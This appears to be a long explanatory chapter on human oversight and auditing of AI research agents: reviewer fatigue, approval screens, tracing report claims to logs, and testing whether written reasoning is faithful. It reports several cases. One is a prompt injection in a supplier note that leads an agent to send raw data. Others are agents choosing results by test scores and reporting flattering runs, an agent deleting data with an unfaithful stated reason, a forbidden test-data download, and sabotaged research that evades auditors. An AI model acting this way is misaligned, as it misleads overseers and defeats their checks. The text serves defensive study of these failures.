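Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that reviewers relaxed because the agents got better, since they had no direct measure of code quality and the agents received updates during the period. They favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also comment less, so the two explanations are hard to separate in this study.

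### A model of reviewer fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if reviewers wear out. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has handled so far, and *r*(ℓ) the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at that point. Then

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor, *r*<sub>min</sub>, which Turan sets at 0.2. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25:

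| Requests reviewed | Calculation | Chance of catching a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 1 − 0.02 × 20 | 0.6 |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 0.2 |

After 65 requests, the reviewer misses four dangerous actions out of five, however many more arrive.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a programming agent, chosen to include many hard cases. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system sent actions above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the others run. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57% when the reviewer saw all 125 actions to 42% when the reviewer saw only the 64% with the highest risk scores, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

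The formula explains most of the improvement. The reviewer's average reliability is about one half over 125 requests but about two thirds over 80 (64% of 125), because fewer requests arrive after reliability has fallen to its minimum. Exempting even more actions from review would keep the reviewer fresher, but would let more dangerous ones run unreviewed. The best threshold balances the losses from fatigue against those from unreviewed actions, and it depends on the reviewer's capacity. For a reviewer who stays fresh for 50 requests, the best share to review is 72%.

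Turan assumed the fatigue curve's shape, its slope of 0.02 and its floor, rather than fitting them to data from people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs and that breaks don't reduce fatigue. To measure how far raters agree about which actions are risky, Turan used three AI personas instead of people. They agreed only moderately, and the labels used to score the simulation are one person's judgement. The model does show that more review can fail to improve safety under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't establish that a laboratory should review 64% of actions.

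### Better requests, and fewer of them

An approval form can help by describing what an action will do as well as showing the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

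Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
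| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The analysis was not preregistered, and half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than real reviewers would meet. Where the violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers using either of the fuller screens approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests.

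For the catalyst group, a request that describes consequences might read: "This will use $3,600 of reagents and robot time. The ranking comes from a model trained on 191 of your 200 catalysts; the agent removed the other nine." Each statement should link to the record behind it, and software should generate the text from the trace rather than from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident summary could itself produce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

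Grouping approval requests can reduce their number without taking control away from the user. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together and decides whether to keep them. The user sees which files changed instead of a series of commands that might change them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer responses from the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting review, so the user could reject them. A real user might not do so, especially at the end of a long list.

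The catalyst agent could do all its work up to the shortlist in such a holding area, and the chemist would review the combined result once. The method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as running a synthesis or reading a confidential file. YoloFS therefore prompts for approval before it opens sensitive files.

Routing by risk sends only the more dangerous or doubtful actions to a person. Besides the gain in Turan's simulation, this makes it harder for an attacker to wear the reviewer down. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review, and never when it sent about a quarter of them. With enough cover, the attack succeeded under both settings.

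Routing depends on a risk score that may be wrong. On Turan's hard cases, the scoring model could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones for review too. A shorter list also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, the filtering model forwarded all seven overreaching actions and removed most of the harmless ones, so 70% of the prompts people saw were overreach. People still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Fatigue was probably not the main problem in such a short session, and they may not have seen the actions as objectionable. A warning that the action went beyond the original request might have helped more than a shorter queue.

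### Keeping reviewers alert

A group can measure how well its reviewers perform by mixing test requests with known faults into the real ones. A colleague might prepare a synthesis request whose shortlist comes from a model trained on its own test data, and see whether the chemist refuses it. The harness has to keep the test request from reaching the robot even if the chemist approves it. Sterz and colleagues report that showing people a system's errors during training can help them recognise such errors later, so the tests may also improve the reviewers' performance.

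The evidence for test requests in this setting is indirect, because none of the permission studies tried them. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate this way also takes many reviews. If the chemist catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the estimated rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%, and at an hour each those 20 reviews would cost $1,200. Test requests therefore suit frequent, short approvals better than occasional long ones. The planted faults should vary, since a reviewer may learn to recognise them and relax about everything else.

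Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long unbroken runs of approvals, but tested neither idea. Turan's formula illustrates the possible benefit of rotation. One reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles 50 requests ends at a reliability of 0.5, whereas two who take 25 each stay at 1.0. But the second reviewer has to learn the project first, and in a small laboratory nobody else may know enough about catalysts. Even a rested colleague from another group is not a safeguard if they don't understand the requests they approve.

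Requiring a written reason can make people take more care, because they expect to have to defend the decision. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* proposes recording reasons for individual decisions so that others can inspect whether the researcher understood and endorsed them. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. The catalyst group should therefore ask for a reason with approvals as well as refusals, and keep it short and specific, such as "I checked the nine deleted rows; seven have repeat measurements that disagree" rather than "looks fine". If the chemist has an AI model write the reason, it is not evidence of the chemist's judgement.

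Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's answer has more experimental support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Sterz and colleagues explain that seeing a system's output first makes people notice the evidence that agrees with it, but also that people like systems less when forced to think for themselves first. The chemist could look at a plot of the 200 activity values and mark any suspicious ones before opening the agent's list of deletions. This would take a few minutes, and the chemist could then check the values where the two lists differ.

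### More output than anyone can read

These remedies improve the decisions a person makes, but agents can produce work faster than any person can review it. The median decision with Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen took 33 seconds. At that pace, deciding on each of the 2,021 model turns in the 50-hour AFS project would take almost 19 hours without a break, and judging a scientific analysis usually takes far longer than half a minute. Several agents working at once multiply the load. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said there was no way to go through all the permission requests, and another could not follow what the agents working under the main one were doing.

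Reviewers can respond by reading a sample of the steps, which works well for recurring faults but badly for one-off faults. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of steps, a mistake that affects 50 separate steps has a 92% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>), while a single wrong deletion has a 5% chance. The nine catalysts were all deleted in one step, so the chemist would probably miss the deletion unless the group required the sample to include every deletion.

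Reviewers can read summaries instead, but then they are relying on whatever wrote them. Of the practitioners surveyed, 42% admitted that they sometimes cut short or skipped even the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. More transparency can make this worse, because the permanent logs the same practitioners wanted would give them more to read. An audit agent can search the logs for them, but somebody then has to check the audit agent's work.

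A group that cannot keep up has to reduce either the work that needs judgement or the pace of the agents. Hard limits can replace some decisions. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions automatically, the number of harmful actions that one test agent carried out in 120 runs fell from 52 to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. Software can enforce a rule like "summary totals only" this way because it can trace where a file's contents came from, but it can't enforce "choose an interesting hypothesis". For decisions like that, the group can either let the agent proceed, without claiming that a person approved each choice, or have it wait for approval.

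### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer's competence comes largely from having done the work. A chemist who has cleaned many spreadsheets of catalyst data knows that a strange value can be a typing error, a faulty instrument or the most interesting sample in the set. Someone who has only approved an agent's cleaning may not know what to look for. Sterz and colleagues list domain expertise as one source of a reviewer's epistemic access, giving the example that physicians who know a disease well are better at recognising a system's wrong diagnoses.

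There is some evidence that working with AI weakens learning. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with programming agents completed their initial tasks better but understood the code less well. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Misplaced confidence is especially bad for approval, because reviewers who don't realise they are out of their depth will click "approve" instead of asking for help.

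Those studies looked at people who are still learning, so they don't establish whether experienced scientists lose skills they already have, or how quickly. Years without practice very likely have some effect. But an expert who stops cleaning data may spend the time designing experiments, and could get better at judging the 12 syntheses but worse at judging the nine deletions.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on what makes work motivating, recommends giving reviewers a role that they find meaningful and can become good at. A reviewer who clicks through requests all day has no such role. The chemist, as well as the students, could stay in practice by cleaning the data by hand for one project in ten. The group should subtract those hours when it estimates how much time the agent saves.

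Practice can't prepare a reviewer for a method that nobody in the group has ever known. If the agent replaced its four models with a quantum-chemical calculation that the chemist didn't understand, the chemist could not meaningfully approve it. The chemist could still approve a trial of two samples and judge the method by whether its predictions came true.

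## Checking a finished report against the record

When the catalyst agent finishes, the chemist has a short report and a much longer record. Approving actions during the run doesn't show that the report describes them correctly, or that each number in it comes from the right experiment. Someone has to compare the report with the record, preferably before the robot starts $3,600 worth of syntheses.

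### From claims to verdicts

An audit of a finished report has five steps:

1. List the claims. Each should be a single statement that could be right or wrong, and the list should include those in tables and captions.
2. Follow each claim to the result behind it, then to the code that produced the result and the data that the code used.
3. Search the record for runs that the report leaves out, such as failed attempts, other random seeds and discarded models.
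4. Rerun the results that matter most to the decision at hand.
5. Record a verdict on each claim, with the evidence for it and the checker's name.

The checker should work from the original files instead of the agent's description of them. A checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes confirming that every function and file named in the report exists, that the parameter values match the code, and that the reported numbers match the raw results. The checker also opens each cited paper and confirms that it supports the sentence that cites it.

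*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading the code and rerunning it catch different errors. Reading can reveal that a method described in the paper is missing from the code, but not whether the current code produced the reported numbers. Rerunning can reproduce the numbers even if the code does something other than what the paper describes. For example, a script with the figure 0.86 typed into it will print 0.86 every time. Shen and colleagues' auditing system, ReAgent, therefore does both. It is allowed to correct a file path to get an experiment running, but not to change the method, because the result would no longer test the original claim.

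Verdicts need more categories than "true" and "false". When ReAgent tests a claim by running code, the possible outcomes are matched, mismatched, blocked and not reproduced. Many claims can't be tested. Shen and colleagues found that 92 of 188 repositories produced by automated research agents lacked something essential, in 79 cases a dataset or a trained model. They classed these as unverifiable, not inconsistent. Counting them as failures would attribute errors to the agents without evidence, and leaving them out of the total would overstate the share of the work that had passed a check.

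A problem with an experiment also has to affect the verdict on every claim that relies on it. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system that does this in three stages. First, a reviewing model inspects the evaluation code and its output. Next, the system lists the experimental claims in a ledger and marks each as supported, partially supported or invalidated. It can't mark a claim as supported while the experiment behind it has a failed check. Finally, a new reviewer with no memory of the earlier conversation compares the numbers in the manuscript with the ledger and the raw files. A failed check in the first stage doesn't stop the run, so a group using a system like this still has to decide who acts on it.

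### Auditing "the best of four models"

Suppose the catalyst report says: "We trained four models on the 200 catalysts. Model 3 performed best, with an accuracy of 0.86, and we used it to select 12 promising compositions." The chemist searches the trace for every training run and finds six. The agent had trained the other three models once each and model 3 three times, with different random seeds. Model 3's accuracies were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.82, and the agent reported the highest.

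| Claim | What the chemist finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trained four models | Four kinds of model, but six training runs | Supported, with two runs left out |
| It used the 200 catalysts | Step 9 removed nine of them | Contradicted |
| Model 3's accuracy is 0.86 | One seed gave 0.86; the average of three is 0.84 | Partially supported |
| Model 3 performed best | Model 4 scored 0.85 in its only run | Unsettled |
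| The 12 compositions are promising | A ranking by model 3, with no measurements | Untested |

Every number in the report matches a file, so a checker who checked only this would have passed it. The third step of the audit exposed the problem with the comparison. The chemist can resolve it in minutes by training all four models with the same three seeds, once on the 191 remaining catalysts and once on all 200. If model 4 is as good as model 3 and proposes mostly the same compositions, the error barely affects the syntheses. If model 4 proposes different compositions, the chemist should withhold approval.

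Choosing the highest score would exaggerate the accuracy even if the agent had reported every run. Suppose all four models are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.03. If the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the four scores will on average be about 0.03 too high (1.03 standard deviations). With forty models, it would be about 0.065 too high (2.16 standard deviations). The real inflation is probably smaller because the models share a test set, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Scoring the chosen model once on catalysts that played no part in choosing it would avoid this inflation.

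AI research systems do select results this way. Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws in Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. They invented a task to make sure the underlying models hadn't seen it before. In it, a system has to learn hidden rules about sequences of coloured shapes.

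To test whether the systems used test scores to choose candidates, the researchers gave each system five candidate studies, ranked by performance on the training data and on the validation data (data set aside for choosing between models). In one condition, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other, the researchers reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates in both conditions.

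| System | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores strongly influenced both systems, although the experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results they normally report. The findings on the other flaws were more mixed. The AI Scientist chose benchmarks from the easiest of five tiers 47% of the time when its instructions listed the best existing scores, and 18% when they didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data or deliberately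 hid an unfavourable metric. But Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which one the instructions mentioned first, which a paper would be unlikely to disclose.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number can appear in an agent's files without supporting the sentence that reports it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that nine AI agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, a public benchmark whose organisers released the agents' working folders. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The study checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out whether the agents had invented results or misreported real ones.

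Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 were traceable to the right result, and 53 were unsupported. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another credited the new method with the baseline's score, and another presented the result from a single seed as the average of three. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. The other six numbers were not in the files, but they weren't necessarily invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

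The obvious automated check, searching the files for the reported value, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. In one case, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the entry with the closest wording was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also uses context. It finds every entry that matches the reported value, then scores each match by how many words its labels share with the sentence or table cell. It repeats the search with ten decoy values close to the reported one, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its score is above a fixed threshold and higher than every decoy's.

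In the catalyst case, this check could fail if the report says only that "the best model" reached 0.86. The decoys for 0.86 include 0.82, which is also model 2's accuracy. The labels for models 2 and 3 would fit the sentence equally well, so the checker wouldn't certify the number. Naming model 3 in the sentence should resolve the ambiguity for both the checker and human readers.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified in the hand-labelled sample, 78 were traceable (92%). However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numerical claims, and most of those it didn't certify were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A group that treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones,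 while the checker accepted seven. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable. The group could accept numbers that pass both checks and have a person look at the rest.

These figures come from one benchmark and mostly from one person's labels. A second person labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, but only after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Results from the benchmark's AI judge separately support the broader pattern. Papers failed 52% of its tests of whether the text matched the code, but only about 1% of its tests for results typed directly into the code. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320.

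Checking only the headline results may give too favourable a picture. The judge ran two or three number-tracing tests on each paper and rated the agents opus-5.5 and sol-5.6 almost equally on integrity. The checker examined every number that had a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It certified 63% of these numbers for sol-5.6 but only 14% for opus-5.5. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that opus-5.5 reports its main results correctly and is less careful elsewhere, but they say confirming this would take more hand-labelling. An auditor can guard against this possibility by checking a few randomly chosen minor claims as well as the important ones.

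### Four measures of auditability

A group that audits many reports may want to measure how well each one can be checked. *From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard, a set of four measures. The last column gives invented figures for a longer catalyst report with ten claims.

| Measure | Calculation | Catalyst report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete recorded path to their sources ÷ all claims | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
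| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports ÷ all such conflicts | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim, from a sample | 60 minutes ÷ 5 claims = 12 minutes |

A misattributed number lowers a report's soundness but not its coverage. If the report links its accuracy figure to the result for the wrong model, the path is complete, but the source doesn't support the claim.

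To calculate soundness, a checker gives each pair of claim *c* and cited source *s* a score *v*(*c*, *s*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. Soundness is the share of pairs that score above a threshold τ:

*PSnd* = (number of pairs with *v*(*c*, *s*) > τ) ÷ (number of pairs)

The threshold depends on the field and can change the result considerably. If three citations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, soundness is 0.67 at a threshold of 0.5 but 0.33 at 0.7. Reports are therefore comparable only if their auditors used the same threshold and scoring method.

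Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure, because the auditor needs to know about every conflict, including those the report leaves out. Suppose two published studies disagree about whether one of the 12 compositions is stable in air, and the agent cites only the favourable one. An auditor who never finds the other study will not count the conflict, and the score will be too high. If there are no conflicts, the measure is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

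Audit effort is the most direct measure of whether people can realistically check a report, but it requires experts to time themselves. *From Fluent to Verifiable* suggests counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an automatic substitute. That count could mislead, since five links to exact values may be quicker to follow than one link to a huge log. Average audit time also hides variation between claims. If the five claims in the sample took 3, 4, 6, 12 and 35 minutes, the last accounts for more than half the total, and the group should find out why.

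The standard is a proposal, and the paper illustrates it with a constructed example. The example has four sources and three claims about whether language models answer more accurately when they can retrieve documents. An answer with no explicit links between evidence and conclusions scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while a fully linked version scores 1.0 on all three. The example shows how the measures work but doesn't show that reports with higher scores contain fewer errors.

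None of the four measures would reveal the two missing training runs, because they start from claims in the report and the sources behind them. They also weight every claim equally, so an unsupported statement about the software version lowers the coverage score as much as an unsupported claim that model 3 is best. The measures are useful for comparing systems or tracking improvement, but a decision about the 12 syntheses should rest on the verdicts for individual claims.

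### How much the record helps

Experiments suggest that AI auditors detect flaws much better when they have access to the record. For each of their four flaws, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked a language model to identify the flawed ones. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. When the flaw was selecting results by their test scores, the share of flawed projects that the model caught rose from 32% to 67%. A paper reports the selected result, so the others are usually visible only in the log.

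Queen and colleagues ran a similar test on individual claims. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this for five different selections. An AI auditor then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

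*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace and 0.268 without it. For comparison, if 25 claims should be flagged, an auditor that flagged 24 of them and one other claim would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96.

The lower F1, 0.268, is below the 0.67 that flagging all 50 claims would have scored. It corresponds to the auditor finding only four or five of the 25 altered claims, if at least half its flags were correct. But only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and an auditor with no trace often has good reason to answer "uncertain". The comparison therefore shows that the auditor needed the trace to identify the altered claims, but not that its judgments without the trace were worse than guessing.

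How the trace was organised also mattered. The same auditing models did less well with the records of two other systems, even when those records contained the necessary evidence. In one, a reported coverage of 58.7% should have been 44.3%, but auditors had to follow a pointer from a summary to another file to discover this, and only three of six did. In another, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was scattered across several experiments, and all three auditors missed it. Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's record with auditing in mind, so a group should probably expect worse results from an ordinary folder of logs.

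The study also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review an AI-written paper containing 36 inserted errors. Four received the paper and the code but were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also received the saved record of the research and an audit agent that could search it.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
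|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but the study doesn't show whether the audit agent caused it, because the more successful group had both a fuller record and an AI system to search it. A third group with the record but no audit agent would help separate the two effects, as would a fourth with an AI assistant but only the paper and code. Each group also had only four people, so one unusually good reviewer could have changed its average considerably.

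Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in the hour. The 19 findings that matched no inserted error may include false alarms and real errors that nobody had planted. The audit agent sometimes made mistakes. In one session, it reported a numerical error, then withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. A reviewer who accepted everything it reported would have added a false finding to the audit.

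### Missed errors and false alarms

Inserting errors lets researchers measure detection because they know the right answers, but inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own. Luo and colleagues added some flaws by hand because the two systems rarely or never produced them. For the human study, Queen and colleagues had language models propose errors, then removed those that seemed too easy or almost impossible to find. A different selection could have given very different detection rates.

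Natural errors can also be harder to find because the report and the record may agree. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify families of related genes, but it grouped genes whose names began with the same letters. It put all genes starting with "CD" in one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. An audit agent found the error after the run. Comparing the report with the code might have missed it, because code that groups genes by name can match its description perfectly. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know that genes whose names start with the same letters aren't necessarily related.

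An AI auditor may also lack that knowledge, especially if it is the same model that did the work. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will jointly miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. Ding and colleagues define reviewer independence as a minimum condition, under which the system that produces a claim must not be the only one that accepts it.

ARIS goes further and recommends a reviewer from a different model family, such as a GPT model to check a Claude model's work. The reviewer receives a question and file locations and reads the files itself, because if it relied on the first model's summary, it might repeat that model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which mixed groups of models gave more varied criticism. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share misconceptions about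 gene names or statistics, so using a different model family reduces the risk of repeated mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

The choice of reviewer can also change the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess 30 of the benchmark papers, using the same criteria as the original judge but different surrounding software. The second judge passed 12 on integrity, while the original had passed six. An audit should therefore record which model gave each verdict and with what instructions, as it would for any other step in the research.

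False alarms become a serious problem when errors are rare. In Luo and colleagues' test, the auditor with logs and code caught 78.3% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose an institute used it to check 1,000 reports, of which 50 (5%) had the flaw:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Sound reports | 285 | 665 | 950 |
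| Total | 324 | 676 | 1,000 |

Only 39 of the 324 flagged reports, or 12%, would be flawed. In the original test, where half the projects had the flaw, about 72% of the flags were correct. The auditor's error rates are the same in both cases, but here it has far more sound reports to flag by mistake. Running all four tests on every report would produce more false flags. At the measured error rates, and if the tests' mistakes were independent, a completely sound report would have a 77% chance of failing at least one test.

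The audit could still help the institute decide where to look. The flaw is present in 12% of the flagged reports and 1.6% of the others, so a person's time is better spent on the flagged ones. If each flag took ten minutes to confirm or dismiss, the 324 flags would take 54 hours. The institute could reduce that time by requiring the auditor to cite the exact line or result behind each flag, which would make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

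Both kinds of error are likely to be worse when someone is trying to mislead the auditor. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that reviewers with full records barely beat chance at recognising deliberately corrupted research. The reviewers' AUROC was 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

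### After a confirmed error

Because many flags are false, a finding should be confirmed before anyone changes the report, as the checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* requires. The checklist also recommends keeping corrections small and precise. An error in a name or a parameter should be corrected everywhere it appears.

A confirmed error in the research itself requires more work, as DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download of test data illustrates. The audit agent traced stored predictions that the system was using back to the download and identified the round in which it had happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the earlier saved state, resumed the run under tighter restrictions, and used the audit agent again to check whether the fix had worked. It found no further access to the test data in later rounds.

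Restoring an earlier state removes everything the agent did afterwards, including work the error didn't affect. It also doesn't change claims that have already left the system, such as a number in a draft paper or a decision to order reagents. The group needs to know which of those claims depended on the faulty result.

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording these dependencies as support sets. A support set is a group of results that together are enough to support a claim. A claim can have several support sets, as well as premises it requires whichever set supports it. The claim stands as long as at least one set is complete and every required premise remains accepted.

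Suppose the robot has made composition 7, and the group claims that it is more active than any catalyst in the spreadsheet. One support set contains the robot's measurement and the instrument's calibration. The other contains a partner laboratory's measurement. The required premise is a test confirming that the sample is composition 7. If the calibration is wrong, the first set fails, but the partner's measurement still supports the claim. If the identity test is wrong, the claim loses its support even though both measurements are intact, because nobody knows what material was measured. A simple list of supporting evidence wouldn't show the difference between these cases.

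If the chemist rejects the nine deletions, everything that depends on the cleaned data needs to be rechecked, including model 3's accuracy and the approval of the syntheses. Kumar and colleagues' system marks a claim as "stale" when its recorded evidence no longer holds, though the claim may still be true, and blocks the export of any manuscript that relies on it. If model 3 proves just as accurate on all 200 catalysts, the group can restore the claim with the new result as its evidence.

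Withdrawing the right claims requires a nearly complete record of dependencies. In tests on artificial research records with every link in place, the system withdrew exactly the right claims. Deleting 5% of the links left 17% of the manuscript statements that should have been blocked, and deleting 10% left 24%. These failure rates exceed the share of deleted links because a claim that needs several results can wrongly remain if just one of its links is missing. False links also caused errors by making claims appear to have alternative support.

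Kumar and colleagues also replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, and in every case the system marked the affected claim and later restored it with the new evidence. But they had written the links themselves and did not test how completely research agents would record such links. After a serious error, the catalyst group should therefore search its drafts, slides and emails for the affected numbers too. The withdrawn claim should stay in the record with the reason for its withdrawal, because the agent may otherwise find 0.86 in an old file and report it again.

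## Reading the agent's written reasoning

Before letting the agent clean the next dataset alone, the chemist will want to know why it deleted nine catalysts in step 9. The only explanation in the trace is the sentence the model wrote just before the deletion: "Nine activity values look like measurement errors".

The agent's sentence explaining the deletion is weaker evidence than the log entries around it. The chemist can confirm the deletion by comparing the two spreadsheets, and can detect a falsified log by checking it against a second record, but no second system recorded the agent's reasons. The model generated both the sentence and the command that followed token by token. Nothing in that process guarantees that the sentence describes what led to the command, so someone has to test whether it does.

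A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces while working towards an answer. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the output. Faithful reasoning can still be bad. If a model deletes nine measurements because their values look odd, and gives that as its reason, its reasoning is faithful even if all nine measurements were correct.

### Planting a hint

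Researchers usually can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce a known one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its written reasoning.

Suppose a tester asks a model whether (A) iron, (B) tungsten, (C) copper or (D) gold has the highest melting point, and the model answers B. The tester adds the hint "A professor of metallurgy thinks the answer is A" to the question, and the model answers A. If the model's reasoning includes "the professor is probably right", the reasoning is faithful on this test. If the reasoning mentions only that iron has strong bonds and needs a very hot furnace, it is unfaithful, because the same model chose tungsten without the hint. If the model still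 answers B, the tester excludes the case, since the hint had no visible effect for the reasoning to acknowledge.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

The chemist could run a similar test on step 9, using the saved input. Suppose that step 8 had printed a table of unusual catalysts, listing each one's activity and a trial model's error in predicting it. The agent may have deleted the nine catalysts for the poor reason that they were hard to predict. The chemist makes a copy of the input without the prediction errors and runs the step 20 times with each version. In this invented case, the agent deletes the nine in 18 runs with the prediction errors and in 4 runs without them, and every time it gives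 measurement errors as the reason.

The prediction errors evidently cause most of the deletions, but the agent doesn't mention them in its reasoning. If seeing the errors never prevents a deletion, they account for about 14 of the 18. The chemist still can't tell whether the original deletion was one of the 14 or one of the four that would have happened anyway. But the decision about future datasets depends on what the agent tends to do, and the 40 runs are good evidence of that.

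### What the tests have found

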